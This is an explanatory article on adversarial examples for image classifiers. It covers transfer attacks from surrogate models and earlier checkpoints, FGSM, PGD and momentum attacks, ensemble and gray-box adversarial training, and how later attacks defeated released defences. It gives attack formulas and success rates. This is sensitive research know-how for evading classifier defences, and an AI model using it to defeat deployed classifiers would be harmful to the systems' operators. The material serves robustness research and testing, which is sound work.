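# Earlier checkpoints and surrogate models as sources of adversarial examples: use in adversarial training and robustness testing, and limits

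## Background: adversarial examples, surrogate models and checkpoints

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. This perturbation is usually too small for a person to notice. A perturbation computed on one model often also causes errors in a second model, even when the two have different designs or were trained on different data. Researchers call this transfer.

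Developers of image classifiers use transfer in two ways. Some train a classifier on images perturbed using other models, or earlier saved versions of the classifier itself, so that it learns to label such images correctly. Others use such perturbations to test a finished classifier. In both cases, how much weaker are these perturbations than ones computed on the model under attack, and when do they help anyway? Much of the answer follows from one line of calculus, which requires a few definitions.

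### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a malware detector labels a program benign or malicious. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values, computes a probability for each class, and outputs the most probable one. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$.

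The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong a network with parameters $\theta$ is on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. During training, a program computes how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss.

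An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would change with each *pixel*. The result is the input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, with one entry per pixel. If the entry for some pixel is 0.4, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004. Training and the attack both use backpropagation, so anyone who has the parameters can get the input gradient with roughly as much computation as a training step.

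### The budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition: $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from a natural input $x$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$, called the budget. For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|x' - x\|_\infty$. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every pixel to change by up to 8 at once. A pixel of brightness 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a picture of a panda and a perturbed copy. They look identical to the eye, but the network labels only the original correctly.

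Real attackers don't have to respect a pixel budget, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this model of the attacker is highly limited. They defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails against bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A fixed budget also makes robustness something people can define and, at least in principle, compute.

### FGSM, PGD and momentum

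The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the whole budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The reasoning behind FGSM starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the shift grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. On MNIST, a standard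 set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (on a scale where black to white is 1) raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

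$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack starts at a random point within this budget and recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. I-FGSM, the older iterative version of FGSM, is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

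*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduces MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. Each step follows a running total of past gradients, which reduces the effect of irregularities in any single gradient.

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and with $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Momentum matters mostly for transfer. Dong and colleagues made perturbations on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and applied them to another, Inception v4. On Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and both iterative attacks on 100%. On Inception v4, the rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Iteration without momentum therefore strengthened the attack on Inception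 v3 but weakened it on Inception v4. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the repeated steps settle into a peak of the loss that is specific to the first model.

### Adversarial training

If attacks find inputs that a model misclassifies, the obvious remedy is to train on those inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

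The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, for every batch of images, the program runs an attack, replaces the images with their perturbed versions and takes an ordinary training step on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this last step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on perturbed images did fall steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

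PGD adds a lot of computation to training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, which means seven extra gradient computations for each parameter update. FGSM needs only one, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on FGSM examples can produce a model whose gradients mislead the attack. A third way to approximate the inner maximum is to use a perturbation computed on another model or on an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. The quality of this approximation depends on how well the perturbation transfers to the model being trained.

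### Targets, surrogates and checkpoints

The *target* is the model that someone attacks or tests. A *surrogate* is a different model that the attacker has access to and uses to make perturbations meant for the target. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Developers routinely save checkpoints to recover from crashes or to pick the best version afterwards, so checkpoints are often already available as a source of perturbations. A checkpoint of the target has the same architecture and training data as the target, and lacks only the training that came later.

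In a *direct attack*, which much of the literature calls "white-box", the attacker knows the target's parameters and computes the perturbation on the target itself. In a *transferred attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate or checkpoint and applies it unchanged to the target.

A model shows *gradient masking* when its gradients fail to lead attacks to nearby adversarial examples. The loss may be flat at the image itself and steep a short distance away, or it may have a small bump that points the gradient the wrong way. A direct attack then fails even though the model is not robust. Gradient masking is common enough that evaluators have to test for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a form of it in seven of the nine published defences they examined.

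### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that began the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third, with the same layer sizes as the first network, on the second half. They then perturbed test images until the first network misclassified every one. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these images. The third, trained on the other half of the data, misclassified 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was modest but clear, and it ruled out the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run.

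Three years later Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer into an attack on a remote system. They could send images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and read off its labels, and nothing more. They began with a small set of images, asked the service to label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then shifted each image in the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, asked for labels on the new images, and retrained, repeating the cycle several times. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the surrogate. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google fell at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. (The team had created all of these models on its own accounts.)

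A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), measured transfer more systematically. Its experiments included five neural networks, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 digits. When FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fooled one network, at least 49% of the resulting images also fooled each of the others. For logistic regression, a linear method, the figure was above 94%.

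### How much a borrowed step loses

Why should a linear method transfer so well, and what does a perturbation lose on the way? Write $g_t$ for the input gradient of the target and $g_s$ for that of the surrogate, both at the same image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss changes by about

$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_t$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up. A direct FGSM step sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. Every product is then positive, and the loss rises by

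$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}| = \varepsilon \|g_t\|_1$$

A step taken from the surrogate sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, and the target's loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\, g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \;\le\; \varepsilon \|g_t\|_1$$

The inequality holds because each term of the sum is at most $|g_{t,i}|$. A pixel adds this amount if the two signs agree and subtracts it if they differ. So the borrowed step can't exceed the direct one, but it equals it if the signs agree wherever the target's gradient isn't zero.

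For a four-pixel image with $g_t = (0.4, -0.3, 0.2, -0.1)$ and a budget of 0.1, the direct step raises the target's loss by 0.10, because the absolute values add up to 1.0. If the surrogate's signs are $(+, -, -, -)$, only the third is wrong. The sum becomes $0.4 + 0.3 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$, so the transferred step gains 0.06, which is 40% less. If the only error were on the first pixel, the gain would be 0.02, and on the fourth, 0.08. The number of wrong signs matters less than the share of the target's total absolute gradient on those pixels. When that share exceeds half, the transferred step *lowers* the target's loss. For example, if the first two signs were both wrong, the loss would change by −0.04 and the image would become slightly easier to classify.

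Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version of this comparison. When the budget constrains the straight-line length of the perturbation rather than the largest pixel change, the ratio of transferred gain to direct gain is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In their bound, the size of the target's gradient limits the damage any surrogate can cause, and the alignment of the gradients determines how much of that limit a particular surrogate can reach. To explain why the gradients of separate models align, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. That would fit the very high transfer rates between logistic regression models, though their own tests suggested that it explains only part of the transfer between networks.

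All of this holds only where the loss is nearly linear. The loss is roughly linear for small perturbation budgets, and for larger ones if the model is close to linear. Otherwise, the slope at $x$ poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the budget, and an FGSM step computed from the target model's own gradient may well do worse than one computed from a surrogate or earlier checkpoint.

One version of the inequality holds without linearity. The true inner maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget, including any computed on a surrogate, so a *perfect* direct attack always does at least as well as a transferred attack with the same budget. Real attacks are imperfect, and when a transferred perturbation within that budget fools the target on an image where the direct attack failed, the direct attack has missed a perturbation that works. Gradient masking is the first explanation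 to consider.

### Measures, and when to compare them

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. *Clean accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly with no attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs to which the model assigns any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the particular wrong label the attacker chose.

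For attacks that aim at any wrong label, success rate and robust accuracy should add up to 100%, but they often don't, because some researchers attack only the images that the model already classified correctly. The main CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The attack's success rate is therefore 54.2% over all images, but about 47.5% over the images that were classified correctly before the attack, assuming that the others stay misclassified.

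The same model shows how much the source of a perturbation matters. These are its accuracies at a budget of 8/255:

| Model on which the attack was computed | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on clean images | 85.6% | 86.0% |

This model fails half the time when PGD is run on the model itself, but someone who tested it only with perturbations from the ordinary copy would conclude that it is almost immune.

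The *transfer ratio* measures such a gap by dividing the effect of the transferred attack by the effect of the direct attack on the same target. In the four-pixel example, it is 0.6. In the table, PGD-7 lowers accuracy from its clean level by 37.3 points when computed directly on the target and by 23.1 points when computed on the independent copy, a ratio of 0.62. When the attack is computed on the copy trained on clean images, the ratio is 0.03.

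However, two attacks with similar ratios can fool very different numbers of images after transfer, because the ratio also depends on how often the direct attack succeeds. In the results of Dong and colleagues, perturbations made on Inception v3 fool Inception v4 on 28.2% of images with FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. The ratios are still close, at 0.46 and 0.49, because attacking Inception v4 directly succeeds on 61.0% of images with FGSM and 99.9% with MI-FGSM.

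The choice of attack can make the same target look fairly sturdy or broken, even when the surrogate and the budget stay the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate at a budget of 16/255. Against the older network VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5% of images, FGSM on 54.6% and MI-FGSM on 57.9%. RAP, a later method that searches for broad regions of high loss rather than narrow peaks, succeeded on 87.8%.

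Differences in perturbation budget distort comparisons at least as much. Szegedy and colleagues took the perturbations that fooled their second network on 26.2% of images and scaled them up, without recomputing them, from a typical pixel change of about 0.06 to 0.1. That network's error rate rose to 98%. The error rate of the network trained on the other half of the data rose from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of the larger size caused under 3% error. Budgets also aren't directly comparable across datasets. The 0.3 customary for MNIST equals about 76/255, more than nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the digits stay recognizable only because nearly all their pixels are black or white.

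## Ensemble adversarial training: perturbations from other models

PGD training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation because the dataset contains more than a million photographs, so developers began by training classifiers on single-step attacks. An ordinary Inception v3 network misclassified 69.6% of images under a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256, while a copy trained on such attacks misclassified only 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues showed that much of this gain arose because training had made the attack weaker, not because the network had become more robust. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other models.

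### How training can weaken the attack

Single-step training replaces the worst-case image in the min-max problem with $x_{\text{step}}$, the output of a single-step attack on the current model:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y)\big]$$

For a flexible enough network, this easier problem has at least two very different solutions. In one, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, so the network is robust:

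$$L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In the other, harmful perturbations still exist and the single-step attack misses them:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Both solutions bring the training loss close to zero, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell them apart. The researchers liken the degenerate solution to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

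A single-step attack relies on the gradient at one point, so a small irregularity in the loss there can make the attack fail. Suppose an image has a single pixel and the perturbation budget is 0.1. Raising the pixel by 0.1 would increase the loss from 0.1 to 3, while lowering it by 0.1 would leave the loss unchanged. If a small ripple around the original value makes the loss fall over the first 0.01 of the increase, FGSM lowers the pixel, and the network classifies the result correctly. The harmful perturbation, raising the pixel by 0.1, still exists, but FGSM misses it. This is gradient masking, produced here by ordinary training rather than by design.

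### Evidence from ImageNet and MNIST

The ImageNet experiments used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves every pixel by the full budget towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss after this one step was 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The single step approximated the inner maximum poorly even on the ordinary model, and training on it made the approximation worse.

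Transferred attacks showed the problem more clearly. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of Step-LL examples computed on itself but 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4. If the model's loss were linear, a step computed on another model could never raise it more than a step of the same size computed on the model itself.

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary networks less often than perturbations computed on ordinary networks did, so the training had weakened the attack itself. If a trained network had merely learned to recognise the pattern that Step-LL leaves in an image, perturbations computed on it should still have fooled other networks about as often as before.

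If the trouble lies in a small region around each image, an attacker can step out of that region before measuring the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built such an attack, R+FGSM, which starts with a small random step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is random noise with one value per pixel, and $\alpha$ was half the budget. The attack still computes only one gradient. Its Step-LL version raised the direct error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ordinary network's error also rose, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so some of the increase is unrelated to adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network's error rose far more (38 points, compared with 10).

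A two-step attack without the random start, which computes two gradients, raised the adversarially trained network's error to only 58.3%. The gradient at the image was therefore a worse direction to follow than a random one. The effect was weaker for the larger Inception ResNet v2. The random start raised the error of its adversarially trained version from 21.4% to 37.5%, and the two-step attack raised it slightly more, to 41.6%.

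The random start strengthens only attacks computed on the target model itself. With a random start, perturbations computed on Inception v4 caused 31.4% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL.

The MNIST results were similar. For two convolutional networks, the approximation ratio fell from 17% and 25% to 0%. One of them then had an error rate of 3.7% on direct FGSM examples and 29.3% on examples from a network with a different architecture. A fully connected network that stayed close to linear kept a ratio of 16%, which fits the explanation, since a nearly linear loss can't curve much.

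Tramèr and colleagues also tried training an MNIST network on the random-start attack, R+FGSM, instead. The network classified over 90% of the R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images under PGD-20.

### Borrowing perturbations from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training adds one or more pre-trained models whose parameters never change. For each batch, the program picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of the pre-trained models. It computes Step-LL perturbations on that source, replaces half of the batch with the perturbed images, and takes an ordinary training step. With $k$ pre-trained models, the expected loss on a perturbed image is

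$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k} L\big(\theta,\; x + \delta(\theta_j, x),\; y\big), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta$$

where $\delta(\theta_j, x)$ is the Step-LL perturbation computed on model $j$. Only the term with $j = 0$ contains a perturbation that depends on the parameters in training. The network can't lower the other terms by distorting its own gradients, and has to classify those images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call this decoupling the attack from the model. Earlier checkpoints of the same network would be fixed sources too, which is the idea behind gray-box adversarial training.

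They trained three ImageNet networks this way and later released them. Inc-v3-ens3 is an Inception v3 also trained on perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. Inc-v3-ens4 adds Inception ResNet v2 as a third external source. The number after "ens" counts the external sources plus the network being trained. IncRes-v2-ens is an Inception ResNet v2 also trained on perturbations from ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2.

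Each batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step training, because a developer can compute the pre-trained models' gradients in advance for the whole training set. With three sources in total, only one batch in three on average needs a fresh attack. But training takes longer to converge. The two Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for the version trained only on its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to harder examples and smaller batches. IncRes-v2-ens trained for 175 passes, while an undefended version converges after about 160.

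### A guarantee with a condition

Tramèr and colleagues addressed whether robustness to a few fixed sources carries over to an attacker who uses another source. They used a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Informally, a network that resists the attackers used in training has bounded error against a future attacker, as long as that attacker is not much stronger on average.

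For the formal version, let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be the distributions of perturbed images from the training attackers, and $A^*$ the distribution from the future one. With probability at least $1-\rho$, every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat{R}(h, A_{\text{train}}) - R(h, A^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\rho)}{N}}\right)$$

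The left side is the gap between the average loss on the $N$ training perturbations and the expected loss against the future attacker. $R_N(\mathcal{H})$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random labels. Both this term and the last one shrink as $N$ grows.

The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}$, does not shrink with more data. For any two models in the class, the gap is the difference between how often they agree on a training attacker's images and how often they agree on the future attacker's images. The discrepancy is the largest gap over all pairs of models, averaged over the training attackers. It is small when attacks that separate robust models from fragile ones in training would also separate them later.

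The theorem's numerical guarantee is weak because a class as flexible as large neural networks probably contains some pair of models that agree on one set of images and disagree on the other, which pushes the discrepancy towards its maximum of 1. The theorem is more useful for showing what could go wrong. A future attacker can break the condition by using a better attack method, even with a familiar source model.

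### Results against held-out models

To test the networks, Tramèr and colleagues computed perturbations on three models not used in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, on each model and on all three together. The last column gives the highest error from these 20 combinations.

| Network | Error on clean images | Direct Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
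|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own perturbations only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own perturbations only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Raw error rates understate the improvement because they include images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. For Inception v3, the worst transferred attack added 18.8 percentage points to the clean error after ordinary adversarial training and about 10 points after ensemble adversarial training. For Inception ResNet v2, the increase fell from 14.7 to 6.8 points. But ensemble adversarial training also raised clean error, by roughly two points for Inception v3 and by less than half a point for Inception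 ResNet v2.

Direct attacks still worked against the ensemble-trained networks. Their error on direct Step-LL was somewhat higher than before, because they were trained on fewer such examples, and their errors under direct iterative and random-start attacks were about the same. The earlier adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 64.8% under the random-start attack. The defence is therefore useful only while attackers lack the network's parameters and can't build a good enough surrogate.

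The result is also limited by its test attacks, which are now dated. FGSM transferred best, and the iterative attacks transferred poorly, as Dong and colleagues also found for I-FGSM. Attacking all three held-out models at once gave no advantage. The "worst transferred attack" was therefore in practice a single-step attack, closely related to the one used in training.

### Decoupling or diversity?

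An ensemble stops the network from weakening its own training examples and makes those examples more varied. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the first effect, decoupling, brings most of the benefit. Their main evidence is the comparison between Inc-v3-ens3 and Inc-v3-ens4. The extra source in Inc-v3-ens4 lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points, a statistical tie, and raised the direct Step-LL error by 13 points.

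The approximation ratios indicate less gradient masking when a smaller share of the perturbations was computed on the network itself. Step-LL reached 7% of the iterative attack's loss after ordinary adversarial training, 13% on Inc-v3-ens3 and 18% on Inc-v3-ens4 after ensemble training, and 19% with no adversarial training.

MNIST gives a more mixed picture:

| Network | Own perturbations only | One external source | Three external sources |
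|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Convolutional network C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| Fully connected network D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

*Worst error under transferred attacks with a budget of 0.3. The single external source has the same architecture as the network in training. The three external sources always include ordinary copies of networks C and D.*

A single external source produced all of the improvement for network A and most of it for network C. Network D got worse with one source and improved only with three. Its average error over the attacks also rose from 23.5% to 28.0% with one source, then fell to 15.6% with three. Network D is nearly linear, and training had caused little gradient masking in it, so decoupling had little to repair and only variety could help. On this reading, Tramèr and colleagues are right about networks that suffer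 badly from gradient masking, including the ones that matter on ImageNet.

But their experiments varied only the source models. Every ImageNet training perturbation came from the same Step-LL attack, so the results don't show that a greater variety of *attacks* would have mattered as little.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public contest soon tested the defence against attackers its developers hadn't chosen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted programs that either perturbed images or classified them. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and scored each defence by its average accuracy over all attacks. Attackers couldn't query the defences, had to process 100 images within 500 seconds, and had to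 keep perturbations within a set limit of between 4/255 and 16/255.

IncRes-v2-ens, a baseline entry, ranked first of 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy to classify, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly when they were unperturbed. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's parameters.

In the final round, with 5,000 secret images and 156 submitted attacks, the same network came 56th of 107, with a score of 77.3% and an accuracy of 1.9% against the most damaging attack. By then, attackers had improved their methods, and anyone could compute perturbations directly on the network. The winning non-targeted attack did this by using MI-FGSM on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones. The 1.9% is therefore probably the result of a direct attack and is weak evidence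 about transfer.

Most final submissions used the released network as a component. The second-placed defence randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to IncRes-v2-ens, and scored 92.4%. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, usually called HGD, which scored 95.3%. It placed a network trained to remove perturbations in front of each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged the classifiers' outputs.

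The defences differed widely in worst-case accuracy, which the averages didn't show. HGD's accuracy fell to 11.8% against one of the attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from the 24th-place submission, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to IncRes-v2-ens. Without the random perturbation, the same network's worst-case accuracy was 1.9%. Attackers had computed their perturbations for the network alone and couldn't adapt them to the modified version, so even these attacks were transfer attacks against that defence.

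### Later transferred attacks on the released networks

The three networks became standard targets for new transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM on one surrogate at a time, with a budget of 16/255. The resulting perturbations fooled IncRes-v2-ens on 7.8% to 15.7% of images, depending on the surrogate. Those made on Inception v3 fooled an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 on 48.0%, so the defence worked well against this attack.

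They then attacked the average of six networks' logits, the scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The success rates rose to 37.6% on Inc-v3-ens3, 40.3% on Inc-v3-ens4 and 23.3% on IncRes-v2-ens. In each case the six surrogates included the other two ensemble-trained networks, and robust networks can make stronger surrogates than ordinary ones.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) adds random changes to the image during the attack. At each step, with probability one half, the attack resizes the image slightly and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which keeps it from overfitting to the surrogate. With momentum and six surrogates, this attack fooled the held-out ensemble-trained networks on 44.6%, 44.5% and 39.4% of images at a budget of 15/255,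 compared with 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8% for momentum alone.

The largest jump came from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They noticed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image from ordinary networks, so a perturbation fitted to an ordinary surrogate's regions may miss. Their attack looks for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But convolutional networks respond almost identically to small shifts, so one can compute a single gradient $g$ and average its shifted versions instead. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel $W$:

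$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * g)$$

Blurring the gradient with a 15-by-15-pixel kernel, weighted most heavily at the centre, raised the success rate of FGSM examples made on Inception v3 against IncRes-v2-ens from 7.0% to 22.3%. The surrogate and perturbation budget were unchanged, and the attack still used only one gradient. Ensemble training seems to have given the network much more resistance to fine-grained noise like that produced by Step-LL than to smoother patterns.

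The first four rows of the table below come from that 2019 test, which used four ordinary networks as surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The last two rows come from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), whose strongest attack shuffles and rotates blocks of the image and averages gradients over rescaled copies. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255.

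| Attack | Surrogates | Inc-v3-ens3 | Inc-v3-ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Four ordinary networks | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| MI-FGSM | Four ordinary networks | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Input diversity | Four ordinary networks | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity and translation invariance | Four ordinary networks | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Block shuffling and rescaling | Inception v3 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
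| Block shuffling and rescaling | Inception v3 and v4 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 83.5% |

MI-FGSM with several surrogates fooled Inc-v3-ens3 on 22.8%, 37.6% or 50.5% of images, depending on the paper. Comparing these rates needs some care because the tests used different images, surrogates and numbers of steps, and one allowed slightly smaller perturbations. Comparisons within one test are safer, and in each test the newer method does much better.

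The fifth row is the most damaging for the defence. An ordinary Inception v3 supplied training perturbations to all three networks, yet examples made with that architecture fooled IncRes-v2-ens on two thirds of images once the attack method changed. The theorem's condition failed because training had used only the Step-LL attack, and adding more pre-trained models with the same attack would probably not have prevented this.

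HGD, the competition's winning defence, also proved vulnerable to later attacks. The translation-invariant attack fooled it on 82.6% of images, and the strongest 2025 attack with two surrogates fooled it on 90.8%. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still includes HGD among its five defences, but not the three ensemble-trained networks. In that benchmark, perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled HGD on 5.9% of images with I-FGSM and 73.6% with GRA, a newer gradient-based method.

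## Gray-box adversarial training: perturbations from the model's own checkpoints

Ensemble adversarial training requires training other networks first. Using the network's own earlier checkpoints instead takes little more than disk space. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Venkatesh Babu (2018) introduced a training method based on this idea and a test that attacks a finished network with adversarial examples generated from its own checkpoints. Their method did far better on this test than single-step or ensemble adversarial training. But every attack in the test takes a single step, and the paper has no results under PGD.

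### Attacking a finished network from its checkpoints

Vivek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a small network, LeNet, on MNIST. On the two photograph datasets, they trained for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) and saved a checkpoint after each one. The target was the version with the lowest validation loss, usually from the end of training.

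They then computed FGSM perturbations on every checkpoint, at eight budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and applied them to the target. They plotted the target's accuracy against the checkpoint's epoch, with one curve for each budget, and called this a robustness plot. The usual test, a direct FGSM attack, corresponds to a single point near the right-hand end of each curve.

Vivek and colleagues call the attack "extended white-box" if the checkpoints share the target's architecture and training procedure, and "extended black-box" if either differs. "Gray-box" covers both. Both are transferred attacks, because the perturbations come from parameters the target no longer has.

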